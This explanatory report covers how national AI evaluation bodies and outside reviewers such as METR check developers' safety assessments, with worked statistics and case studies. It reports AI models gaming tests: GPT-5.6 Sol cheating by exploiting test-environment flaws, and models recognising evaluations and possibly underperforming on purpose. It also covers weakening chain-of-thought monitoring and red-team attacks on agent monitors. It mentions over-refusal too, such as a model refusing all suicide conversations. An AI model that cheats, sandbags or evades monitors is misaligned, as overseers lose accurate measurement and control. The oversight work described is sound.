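# How national AI evaluation bodies review the safety assessments of developers and foreign institutes

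## What is a national AI evaluation body, and whose assessments does it review?

A national AI evaluation body is a public institute, or a group of public institutes, that tests AI models or reviews tests of them for a government. Britain founded the first in 2023, and countries including the United States, Japan, Singapore, France and Germany have followed. These bodies are much smaller than the companies whose models they examine, and few of them get to test the strongest models before release. The rest rely on assessments by the developer (the company that trains the model), the British or American institute, or a private testing firm. They can still do useful work if they can check those findings instead of taking them on trust.

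In April 2026 Anthropic, the Californian developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to only a handful of organisations. The company wanted to give them time to fix thousands of security flaws its own tests had found, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model itself and published results. Most other governments had little beyond Anthropic's documents and the British report. The German government had no access at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Months later the country's cybersecurity office, the BSI, was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had still run no tests of its own, according to the government answers to parliament summarised in mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. Those who had access could also lose it. In early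 June the US government ordered Anthropic to let no foreign national use the model, and the company took it offline. The government lifted the ban at the end of the month.

### Evaluation, safety assessment, review, replication

Suppose a developer sets its new model a hundred hacking exercises, each on a small practice network, and the model completes twenty. The developer has run an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. The developer then writes a document concluding that the model would give a criminal little help, citing the score, the filters that block hacking requests, and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. This document is a safety assessment, which uses evaluations and other evidence to argue for a conclusion about a model's risk.

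Review means checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, with or without new tests. A reviewer can find some gaps by reading the document alone. Suppose it reports that a model completed 20 of 100 exercises with one try at each, but a criminal could try ten times. If the model has a one-in-five chance on every try at every exercise, ten tries raise its success rate from 20% to about 89% (one minus 0.8 to the tenth power). If it always completes the same 20 exercises and always fails the other 80, ten tries change nothing. The published score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the reviewer has to ask for the results of repeated tries at each exercise. The reviewer would also ask about elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who gave the model no debugging tools and stopped it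 after ten minutes did not find its limit.

Replication is running the evaluation again, independently, to see whether the result holds. Suppose a second team sets the same hundred exercises under the same conditions, and the model completes twenty-three, compared with twenty in the developer's test. The result holds, since chance alone can shift a score of this size by several points. The conclusion about criminals is still no better supported than before, because if the exercises bear little resemblance to real networks, both teams have measured the wrong thing. If the second team instead allows ten tries and better tools, and the model completes sixty, that team has run a new evaluation. In that case, the developer's conclusion may well have been wrong even though its score was correct.

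### Three kinds of document

The developer's own documents are the longest that a national body reviews, and usually the earliest. A system card comes out with a new model and normally gives scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, results of attempts to break the safeguards, observations of the model's behaviour and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. A risk report is closer to a safety assessment in the strict sense, because the developer sets out how its models could cause serious harm and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sometimes covers several models at once, and their use inside the company as well.

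The third developer document is the model report, which exists because of EU law. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet these duties. Some of these duties concern systemic risk, the large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models. A developer that has signed the part of the code on systemic risk sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, normally before the model reaches the EU market. The report describes the model, documents how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks, justifies going ahead, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The public gets at most a summary.

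Developers tend to leave out of their published documents the material a reviewer would most like to have. They hold back the test questions, partly for good reason, since a published question can end up in the next model's training data and a question about pathogens may be dangerous in itself. They also rarely publish complete records of what the model did. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the testing of AI agents, explains why those records matter. Older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still make a serious mistake on the way, which nobody will notice without reading the steps. The developer also chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish.

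A foreign institute's report usually covers a narrower subject than a developer's. It presents the institute's own test results, often in cybersecurity, with comparisons to earlier models and some account of the method. The institute works for its own government, and much of what it knows stays within that government. When CAISI, the American institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. A reader in Paris or Madrid sees only part of such work, and the missing part may include the tests with the worst results.

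Private evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR or the French company Giskard, write the third kind of assessment. Their reports tend to examine one or two questions in depth and sometimes apply the same test to several developers' models, which a system card cannot do. The reports leave out whatever the developer did not show the evaluators or asked them to keep confidential. As the Associated Press points out, the big developers can limit these evaluators' access or drop their evaluations. Evaluators who want access again have some reason to avoid offending the developer, though it is hard to tell from outside how much this affects what they publish.

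A recent ranking illustrates the limits of assessing developers from documents alone. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had seven researchers and governance specialists grade nine developers on risk management, using public data and company submissions. Mistral, the French developer, came last. It told AFP that the criteria suit closed models and penalise "open-weight" ones, which users can download, modify and fit with their own controls. The objection has some merit, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models and placed higher. Max Tegmark, the think tank's president, said that Mistral had not answered the questionnaire. A low grade in such a ranking may reflect poor practice or just a failure to respond, and a government that wanted to know how dangerous Mistral's models are would have to test them.

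### The British, American and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Other evaluation bodies use it as a benchmark for themselves. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*, published by trend, describes Britain as the acknowledged leader in checking models for safety risks and reports that the chipmaker Nvidia is supplying the institute with extra computing capacity, partly for tests of autonomous agents.

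Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It remains a unit of the Commerce Department and tests models for capabilities and safety before and after release. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. It has also stopped publishing its research, so foreign reviewers can no longer read new findings from one of the two governments they relied on.

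National bodies in the EU have to take the AI Office into account, although it is an EU body rather than a national one. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* notes that the office evaluates general-purpose models and can enforce the AI Act. The office also represents the EU in the international network of institutes, which grew out of a declaration that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul in May 2024. The network first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

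### INESIA

France's member of the network is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), which the government launched on 31 January 2025. The official announcement, in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, tasks it with bringing together existing French institutions without creating a new legal entity. Two central departments steer it: the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister, and the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. In *INESIA* (2025), LeMagIT expected it to deliver mainly advisory opinions.

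The four members bring rather different things:

- ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency and reports to the SGDSN. It already publishes guidance on AI, including security recommendations for generative systems, which ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists.
- Inria is the national research institute for digital science and technology. Its head, Bruno Sportisse, argues in Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau* that France needs criteria and test benches of its own, because only then do developers have a reason to talk to French evaluators.
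- LNE is the national laboratory for metrology, the science of measurement, and for product testing. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics.
- PEReN is a government service that gives regulators technical expertise on digital platforms and AI. It answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, and the DGE handles its administration.

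LNE has done an impressive amount of testing, but testing a translation system or a robot is quite different from testing whether a general-purpose model can help someone attack a power grid. ANSSI has expertise in attacks and Inria in models. France is betting that together these bodies can do the work of an institute.

LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes the eleven projects in INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027, four of which support regulation. INESIA is to supply evaluation tools to the 16 or more national regulators responsible for the AI Act, and the DGE is to hold quarterly meetings to update members on how the Act is being applied. ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum (the state service that watches for foreign manipulation of information online), are to build an open-source reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated content. The fourth project, SEPIA,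 has run under ANSSI since 2025 and develops ways to assess the cybersecurity of AI products, including penetration tests for outside auditors to run.

Three more projects concern systemic risks. One covers AI agents, and another covers France's standing in the international network. The third, whose French title includes the word "objectifying", relates most directly to reviewing other people's assessments. LeMagIT describes its aim as providing a real counterweight to developers' analyses of their own models. The public generally has only the developers' own opinion on the gravest dangers, such as offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. INESIA's members intend to select the most relevant research, list and assess ways to reduce the risks, and build test datasets.

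Some of the other projects fall under performance and reliability, where INESIA will organise open challenges on particular evaluation tasks. The rest belong to a shared strand that includes software and hardware for running tests. This equipment may prove as important as the counterweight project, because the federation's members can replicate little without it.

The announced steps are mostly preparation for review. Collecting research and building datasets are necessary, but none of the steps commits INESIA to examining a particular developer's safety assessment and saying whether it is sound. LeMagIT also noted that the most important outputs had no public dates. In July 2026, when France and Germany agreed to cooperate on evaluating models, Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) still referred to the "future" INESIA. That may be a slip,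 but it suggests that the institute had made little impression eighteen months after its launch.

### Germany and other EU states

Germany is the other large member state with such a body. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, trace it to a National Security Council decision on 8 June 2026, and it was formally announced on 31 August. It starts as a virtual institution around a "nucleus" of staff from two existing authorities. The BSI handles security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, handles safety.

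The scope of the institute's testing is unsettled. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while outside proposals extend to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to loss of control over AI. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrates safety problems with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour. Those are faults in finished products, and an institute that spent its time on them would have little to say about the next model like Mythos.

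Elsewhere in the EU, the bodies responsible for AI are mainly supervisors. Spain has had a dedicated agency, AESIA, for some years, but it mainly supervises compliance with the AI Act. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure have led preparations for the same kind of supervision. It is less clear whether either country also intends to test the most capable models itself. Italy, France and Germany all signed the Seoul declaration, but none of them had an institute by July 2024.

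### Evaluating, regulating and certifying

An evaluator reports what a model did in a test and what that implies about its risk. A regulator enforces legal duties and can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. A certifier attests that a product meets a fixed set of criteria. Germany's TÜV organisations, private inspection bodies, will offer certification for AI from 2027. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names the Baden-Württemberg police and a care-advice application among the pilot partners. The scheme is voluntary and applies to an AI system in a particular use, so a certificate for the care application would not show whether the general-purpose model underneath it could help an attacker.

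One body can hold more than one of these functions. The AI Office evaluates and regulates, while INESIA evaluates and equips regulators but has no authority to issue orders. In Germany, interest groups wanted the new institute to be clearly separate from the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur so that developers would trust it and cooperate. The government built the institute's nucleus from those two authorities, though according to Pralle and colleagues, the BSI has since made clear that the institute will do no regulatory or market surveillance work. The Bundesnetzagentur plays a leading role in applying the AI Act in Germany, and the federal states may give it their own powers to supervise AI systems, as Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explains. A developer that shares confidential test results with the institute's safety staff is therefore dealing with people from a regulator. This conflict of roles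 is smaller for general-purpose models, which matter most, because the AI Office in Brussels supervises them.

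## How can a reviewer check a developer's safety assessment?

A reviewer can read the developer's argument, reanalyse the raw results, rerun the developer's tests or design new ones. Each method takes more resources than the one before and catches errors that the earlier ones miss. A small national body could read every major assessment published in a year, but it could probably design new tests for only a few models, so it has to choose which claims justify them.

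### Four depths of review

A reviewer who knows how such tests work can read the developer's argument in a few days, using only the published document. They can spot missing figures, conclusions that go further than the evidence, and dangers the developer never considered. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. That objection doesn't require secret data. But a reader usually can't tell whether a number is wrong, or whether the developer published only the tests that went well.

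To reanalyse an assessment, a reviewer needs the result of every trial and the transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote and did. The reviewer recalculates the scores and checks how the model earned them, because a model scores zero whether it refused a task, ran out of time or wasn't capable of it. There may be far too many transcripts for people to read. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI go through the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Reanalysis can't show what would have happened under other conditions, such as whether a model that ran out of time would have finished with another hour.

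To rerun the tests, a reviewer needs access to the model, the test questions, a computing budget and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A rerun can expose lucky scores, faulty set-ups and settings the developer forgot to write down. The reviewer can also change one condition at a time and measure the effect on the score. However, a rerun repeats any flaw in the developer's choice of test.

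New tests require all of this plus experts in the danger being tested, such as virologists or professional hackers. These tests can reveal problems that the developer didn't look for. In March 2026 a METR staff member reported on three weeks spent attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, according to METR's *Updates*. A new test that reveals no problems is harder to interpret, since the reviewers may not have thought of the right attack or may have had too little access to try it.

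At any depth, the reviewer has the same questions to answer:

1. What exactly does the developer claim?
2. Did the developer test the model it released?
3. Was the elicitation strong enough?
4. Did test material leak into the training data?
5. Did the model recognise the test?
6. Is the scoring valid?
7. Did the developer fix the risk threshold before seeing the results?
8. Does the conclusion follow?

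The order saves work. If the developer tested the wrong model, for example, the reviewer may not need to argue about the scoring.

### The claim and the model

To check a claim that "the risk is very low", a reviewer has to know which harm the developer means, which models the claim covers, and who is using them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The conclusion covered the models in use in summer 2025, but METR (2025) pointed out that Anthropic also applied it to future models within a specified scope. A reviewer might accept everything the report says about the existing models and still reject its extension to future ones.

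Developers can also make claims about either the total risk from a model or the risk it adds when rivals already sell something similar. A model may add very little to a risk that is already very large. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered both, but finds it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of the report's core threats. A government worried about another Mythos could agree with the whole report and still learn little about that danger.

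The reviewer next checks which version of the model was tested and whether its safeguards were on. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training, and they often start testing before the last one is ready. An early checkpoint may be weaker than the model that customers get. Testers who are measuring what a model can do want a version that doesn't refuse requests, while those checking whether the safeguards work need the product as sold. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version from OpenAI.

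Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested how Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, behaved as an agent without the extra safeguards applied in production. For a test on covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. Both choices are reasonable, but the scores come from versions that ordinary customers cannot use. A reviewer should ask for each tested version's identifier and date, the safeguards in force, and any later training.

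### Whether the test brought out what the model can do

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way for a developer to understate a danger accidentally, and it is sometimes visible in the document itself. Claude Opus 5 failed some of Anthropic's experiments, and in one 24-hour study costing $10,000 it sat idle for eight hours. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected that any smart user would have stepped in and tried again, and suspected that Anthropic had set the model's effort level too high. He may be right, but only a rerun with supervision and different settings could settle it.

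A reviewer can ask the developer for scores at several computing budgets. Suppose a model completes 20% of the exercises with a given budget, 31% with double and 43% with four times as much. The score is still climbing, so the developer hasn't found the limit. If the scores were 20%, 22% and 22%, more computing alone would be unlikely to help, though better tools still might. Developers can also help outsiders get the most out of a model. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness, and in 2025 it answered an "assurance checklist" that increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A reviewer who can't verify the answers on such a checklist should say that they rest on the developer's word.

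Leaked test material can also distort results, because a model that saw the questions and answers in training may recite the answers instead of working them out. Reviewers who don't have access to the training data can't search it for leaks, but they can reword the questions or write new ones of equal difficulty and see whether the score drops. Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a hacking test, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. In the second case, the model may have learned to refuse the requests in the test but not similar ones.

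Answers can also leak during a test if the model has access to the web. After finding such leaks in a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic updated its list of blocked material and reran the eleven affected problems. The model answered eight correctly again. Its earlier answers to the other three may have depended on the leak, though it could also have failed them on the second run by chance.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. It could behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous skills. Reviewers look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. Reviewing GPT-5's reasoning had helped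 METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

This check may stop working. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its later flagship, had become harder and less reliable. METR also warns that future models that show fewer signs of bad behaviour may only have become better at avoiding detection. A clean set of transcripts is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a very capable model than for a less capable one.

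### Scores and their margins of error

Scoring is valid when a higher score indicates more of what the test is meant to measure, a point Anthropic made in recommendations reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every conversation about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, but it fails the person who needed help. Anthropic also recommends comparing AI graders with human experts. A reviewer can do that on a small scale by having an expert grade a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's grades.

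Scores on capability tests also depend on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures, 57% (40 out of 70) if they are dropped, and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI counted refusals as successes for GPT-6 Astra, according to Martino Lena. That is the cautious choice for a capability test because it avoids mistaking a refusal for inability. But a reader who didn't know about it could badly misread a comparison with another company's model.

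Scores also need a margin of error. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent trials, a simple 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model completes 20 of 100 exercises, the interval runs from about 12% to 28%. With 2 successes in 10 trials, the formula gives an impossible lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for small samples, runs from about 6% to 51%, so a 20% score on 10 trials is consistent with a true success rate of 50%.

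Ten tries at each of ten exercises produce a hundred results, but those results may not be independent. If the model always solves the same two exercises and never solves the other eight, the developer has learned about only ten exercises, and the wider interval is the right one for predicting how the model would do on other exercises.

Tests of safeguards often produce no failures, but that only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. A filter that stopped all 100 dangerous requests in a test could still let through about 3% of dangerous requests in general. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million dangerous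 requests. A developer who wanted to show a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

Even then, the bound holds only for requests like those in the test. A criminal who keeps rewording a request until one version works isn't choosing requests at random, so they may find a weakness that thousands of ordinary trials missed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon doesn't indicate how long the model can keep running. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's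 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, meaning that it exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of this than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
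| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

A hypothetical example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose the test includes ten tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the model solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate on these tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which is the standard rule, 60% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is then below 16 hours under the standard rule and above 16 hours under the other two. A strong model's result depends on the long tasks, and there are few of them.

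A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would think that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, which is the comparison Transformer draws. They wouldn't know that the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The interval of 5 to 40 hours wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only chance variation under one scoring rule, not the effect of choosing another rule. Both of the other estimates fall outside the interval.

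A reader who saw only the 270-hour figure would infer a very large jump, to tasks of nearly seven working weeks, and would not know that many of the counted successes involved cheating. The middle figure is in some ways the least informative, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most useful long tasks. The top of that figure's interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

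METR considered none of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this judgement largely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A second reviewer should therefore spend less time on the 11.3-hour figure and more on the benchmark scores. The reviewer could also rerun the affected tasks with the loopholes closed and the rules stated more clearly, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

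### The threshold and the conclusion

A risk threshold only constrains a developer who set it before seeing the results. The reviewer should look for a dated version of the policy from before the tests and compare its wording with the version used in the assessment. This is a concern with voluntary policies. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for catastrophic risks, at any time. A change may be sensible, since early thresholds were often crude, but the developer should report the results against both the old and new versions.

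The developer also has to write down in advance how to measure the threshold, including the number of tries at each exercise. Otherwise the tester can choose the number of tries that gives the more convenient result.

Finally, even if every number is right, the reviewer should check whether the conclusion follows. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 system card that it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities and has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards that would do very serious damage). How reassuring this is depends on how hard the company looked. Two hundred hours of failed attacks by experts would be decent evidence, but an afternoon would be almost none. The reviewer should ask what result would have changed the developer's mind, and whether the tests could have produced it.

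### What outside reviewers have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give a fairly detailed record of outsiders checking a developer's safety assessment. The first covered the 2025 pilot report, which Bowman and colleagues published alongside METR's review and an internal one, as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's policy. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge the redactions as well as the company's claims. It agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

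The next review covered the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text and other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. Anthropic revised the document during the review. METR (2026) reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately, published both reviews, and expected the public report to follow the later version. Publishing a review of each version is a good practice for a national body to copy, because a single review of the final text would not have shown readers what the company first submitted.

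METR was much more critical in its May 2026 review. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report had relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its summary, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

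METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of public reports is rather weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but METR still found in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

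METR went beyond reviewing documents and spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't have tested. METR's team had some internal disagreements but believed that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

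The finding bears directly on Anthropic's threshold, which is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said that it didn't believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, well above it. Even with a numerical threshold, people can disagree about whether Anthropic has passed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold already, as thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

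Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Rodriguez reports that METR admitted readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious, but it would justify withholding the details from the public, not necessarily from another government's evaluators. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

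### Which claims about Opus 5.5 did outsiders check?

Reviewing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a good exercise for a national body, because the company reaches conclusions in many areas but the card's executive summary cites outside testing for only one.

| Area | Anthropic's conclusion | Outside check cited in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development | Yes |
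| Chemical and biological weapons | It has capabilities relevant to known weapons, but doesn't reach the threshold for novel ones | None |
| Cyberattacks | There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | None |
| Misalignment | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | None |
| Jailbreaks | Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity one | None |

Even the first row needs careful reading, because someone who saw only Anthropic's statement could easily think that METR had confirmed more than it did. Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR's testing (2026) included five tasks, and METR had access to the model over 10 business days. It wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, or would do so with the new model. METR stated that it wasn't trying to verify compliance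 with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it didn't assess the model's alignment.

For misalignment, Anthropic refers to its August 2026 Risk Report, which predates the release of Opus 5.5. A reviewer would have to ask how the report applies to that model. METR published a review of the relevant section on 20 October, four weeks after the model's release. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

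Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an outside tester. A national body should find out which conclusions Frontier Design's testing supports before it treats any of them as independently confirmed. It would then know which claims rest on Anthropic's word alone. A government would probably check the biological and cyber claims first, since a mistake there could hurt people who have never used the model.

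### Disclosing judgement calls

Many choices in a safety assessment have no purely technical answer, including how to count refusals, how much risk is acceptable and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that developers present these choices as technical, which leaves outsiders with nothing to dispute. The Commission can now demand documents from developers, but it may not know which decisions to ask about.

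She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers can't avoid such choices. Developers would state what they decided at each step and why. The Office could compare companies' decisions and ask outliers to explain theirs, but it wouldn't prescribe what to decide. She would add the scheme to the next revision of the Code of Practice.

A developer's choice of when to stop testing can make its results misleading. Suppose a developer tests its filter with 100 dangerous requests, repairs nothing, and repeats the test with new requests until a batch has no failures. It then publishes that batch and claims, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 3%. Such a bound should be wrong no more than one time in 20, but with up to five attempts at a clean batch, the chance of a misleading result rises to as much as 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.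 The published result looks the same as an honest one, but a reviewer could catch the problem by asking for the stopping rule and the results of every batch.

Companies are good at writing paragraphs that explain a decision without revealing much, and the proposed taxonomy could produce many of them. It would work better if each entry included something a reviewer can check, such as the date of the decision and the score under the alternative rule. For example, OpenAI could report Astra's scores with refusals counted both ways, which would add one column to a table.

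Reporting standards address the more technical side. In the recommendations that Ryan reports, Anthropic advises developers to state the statistical uncertainty of their results and to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce it. It also recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests alongside how often it complies with harmful ones, and testing long conversations as well as single questions, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. These are sensible recommendations, but they come from a developer and bind nobody. A national body could turn them into a form that it asks every developer to fill in:

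- the exact version of the model, with its safeguards and settings
- the number of exercises and of tries at each, with the result of every try
- the tools, time and computing budget, and the scores at lower budgets
- the rules for scoring refusals, cheating and crashes, with the scores under other rules
- the checks for leaked answers and for signs that the model recognised the test
- the threshold and the stopping rule, with the dates on which the developer fixed them
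- the tests that the developer ran but left out of the assessment

A developer might refuse to fill in some of the lines, but the body could at least publish which ones.

### Does review only lend the developer credibility?

A sceptic could say that these reviews mainly benefit the companies, since the developer chooses the reviewer, decides what the reviewer sees, and then tells the public that outsiders have checked its work. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, although METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

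The objection is stronger when a review comes after the model's release. METR found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate in May 2026, months after Opus 4.6 was released. The criticism could improve the next report, but it couldn't affect the decision to release that model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of the risk reports, but according to thezvi it hadn't done so for the August report.

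On the other hand, a reviewer who merely lent credibility wouldn't have published the May review, which found that a leading developer's evidence didn't support its conclusion and identified a counting error. The November investigation produced a finding that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. The terms of review can also improve. The several companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication, though METR says it didn't design that pilot to provide robust accountability.

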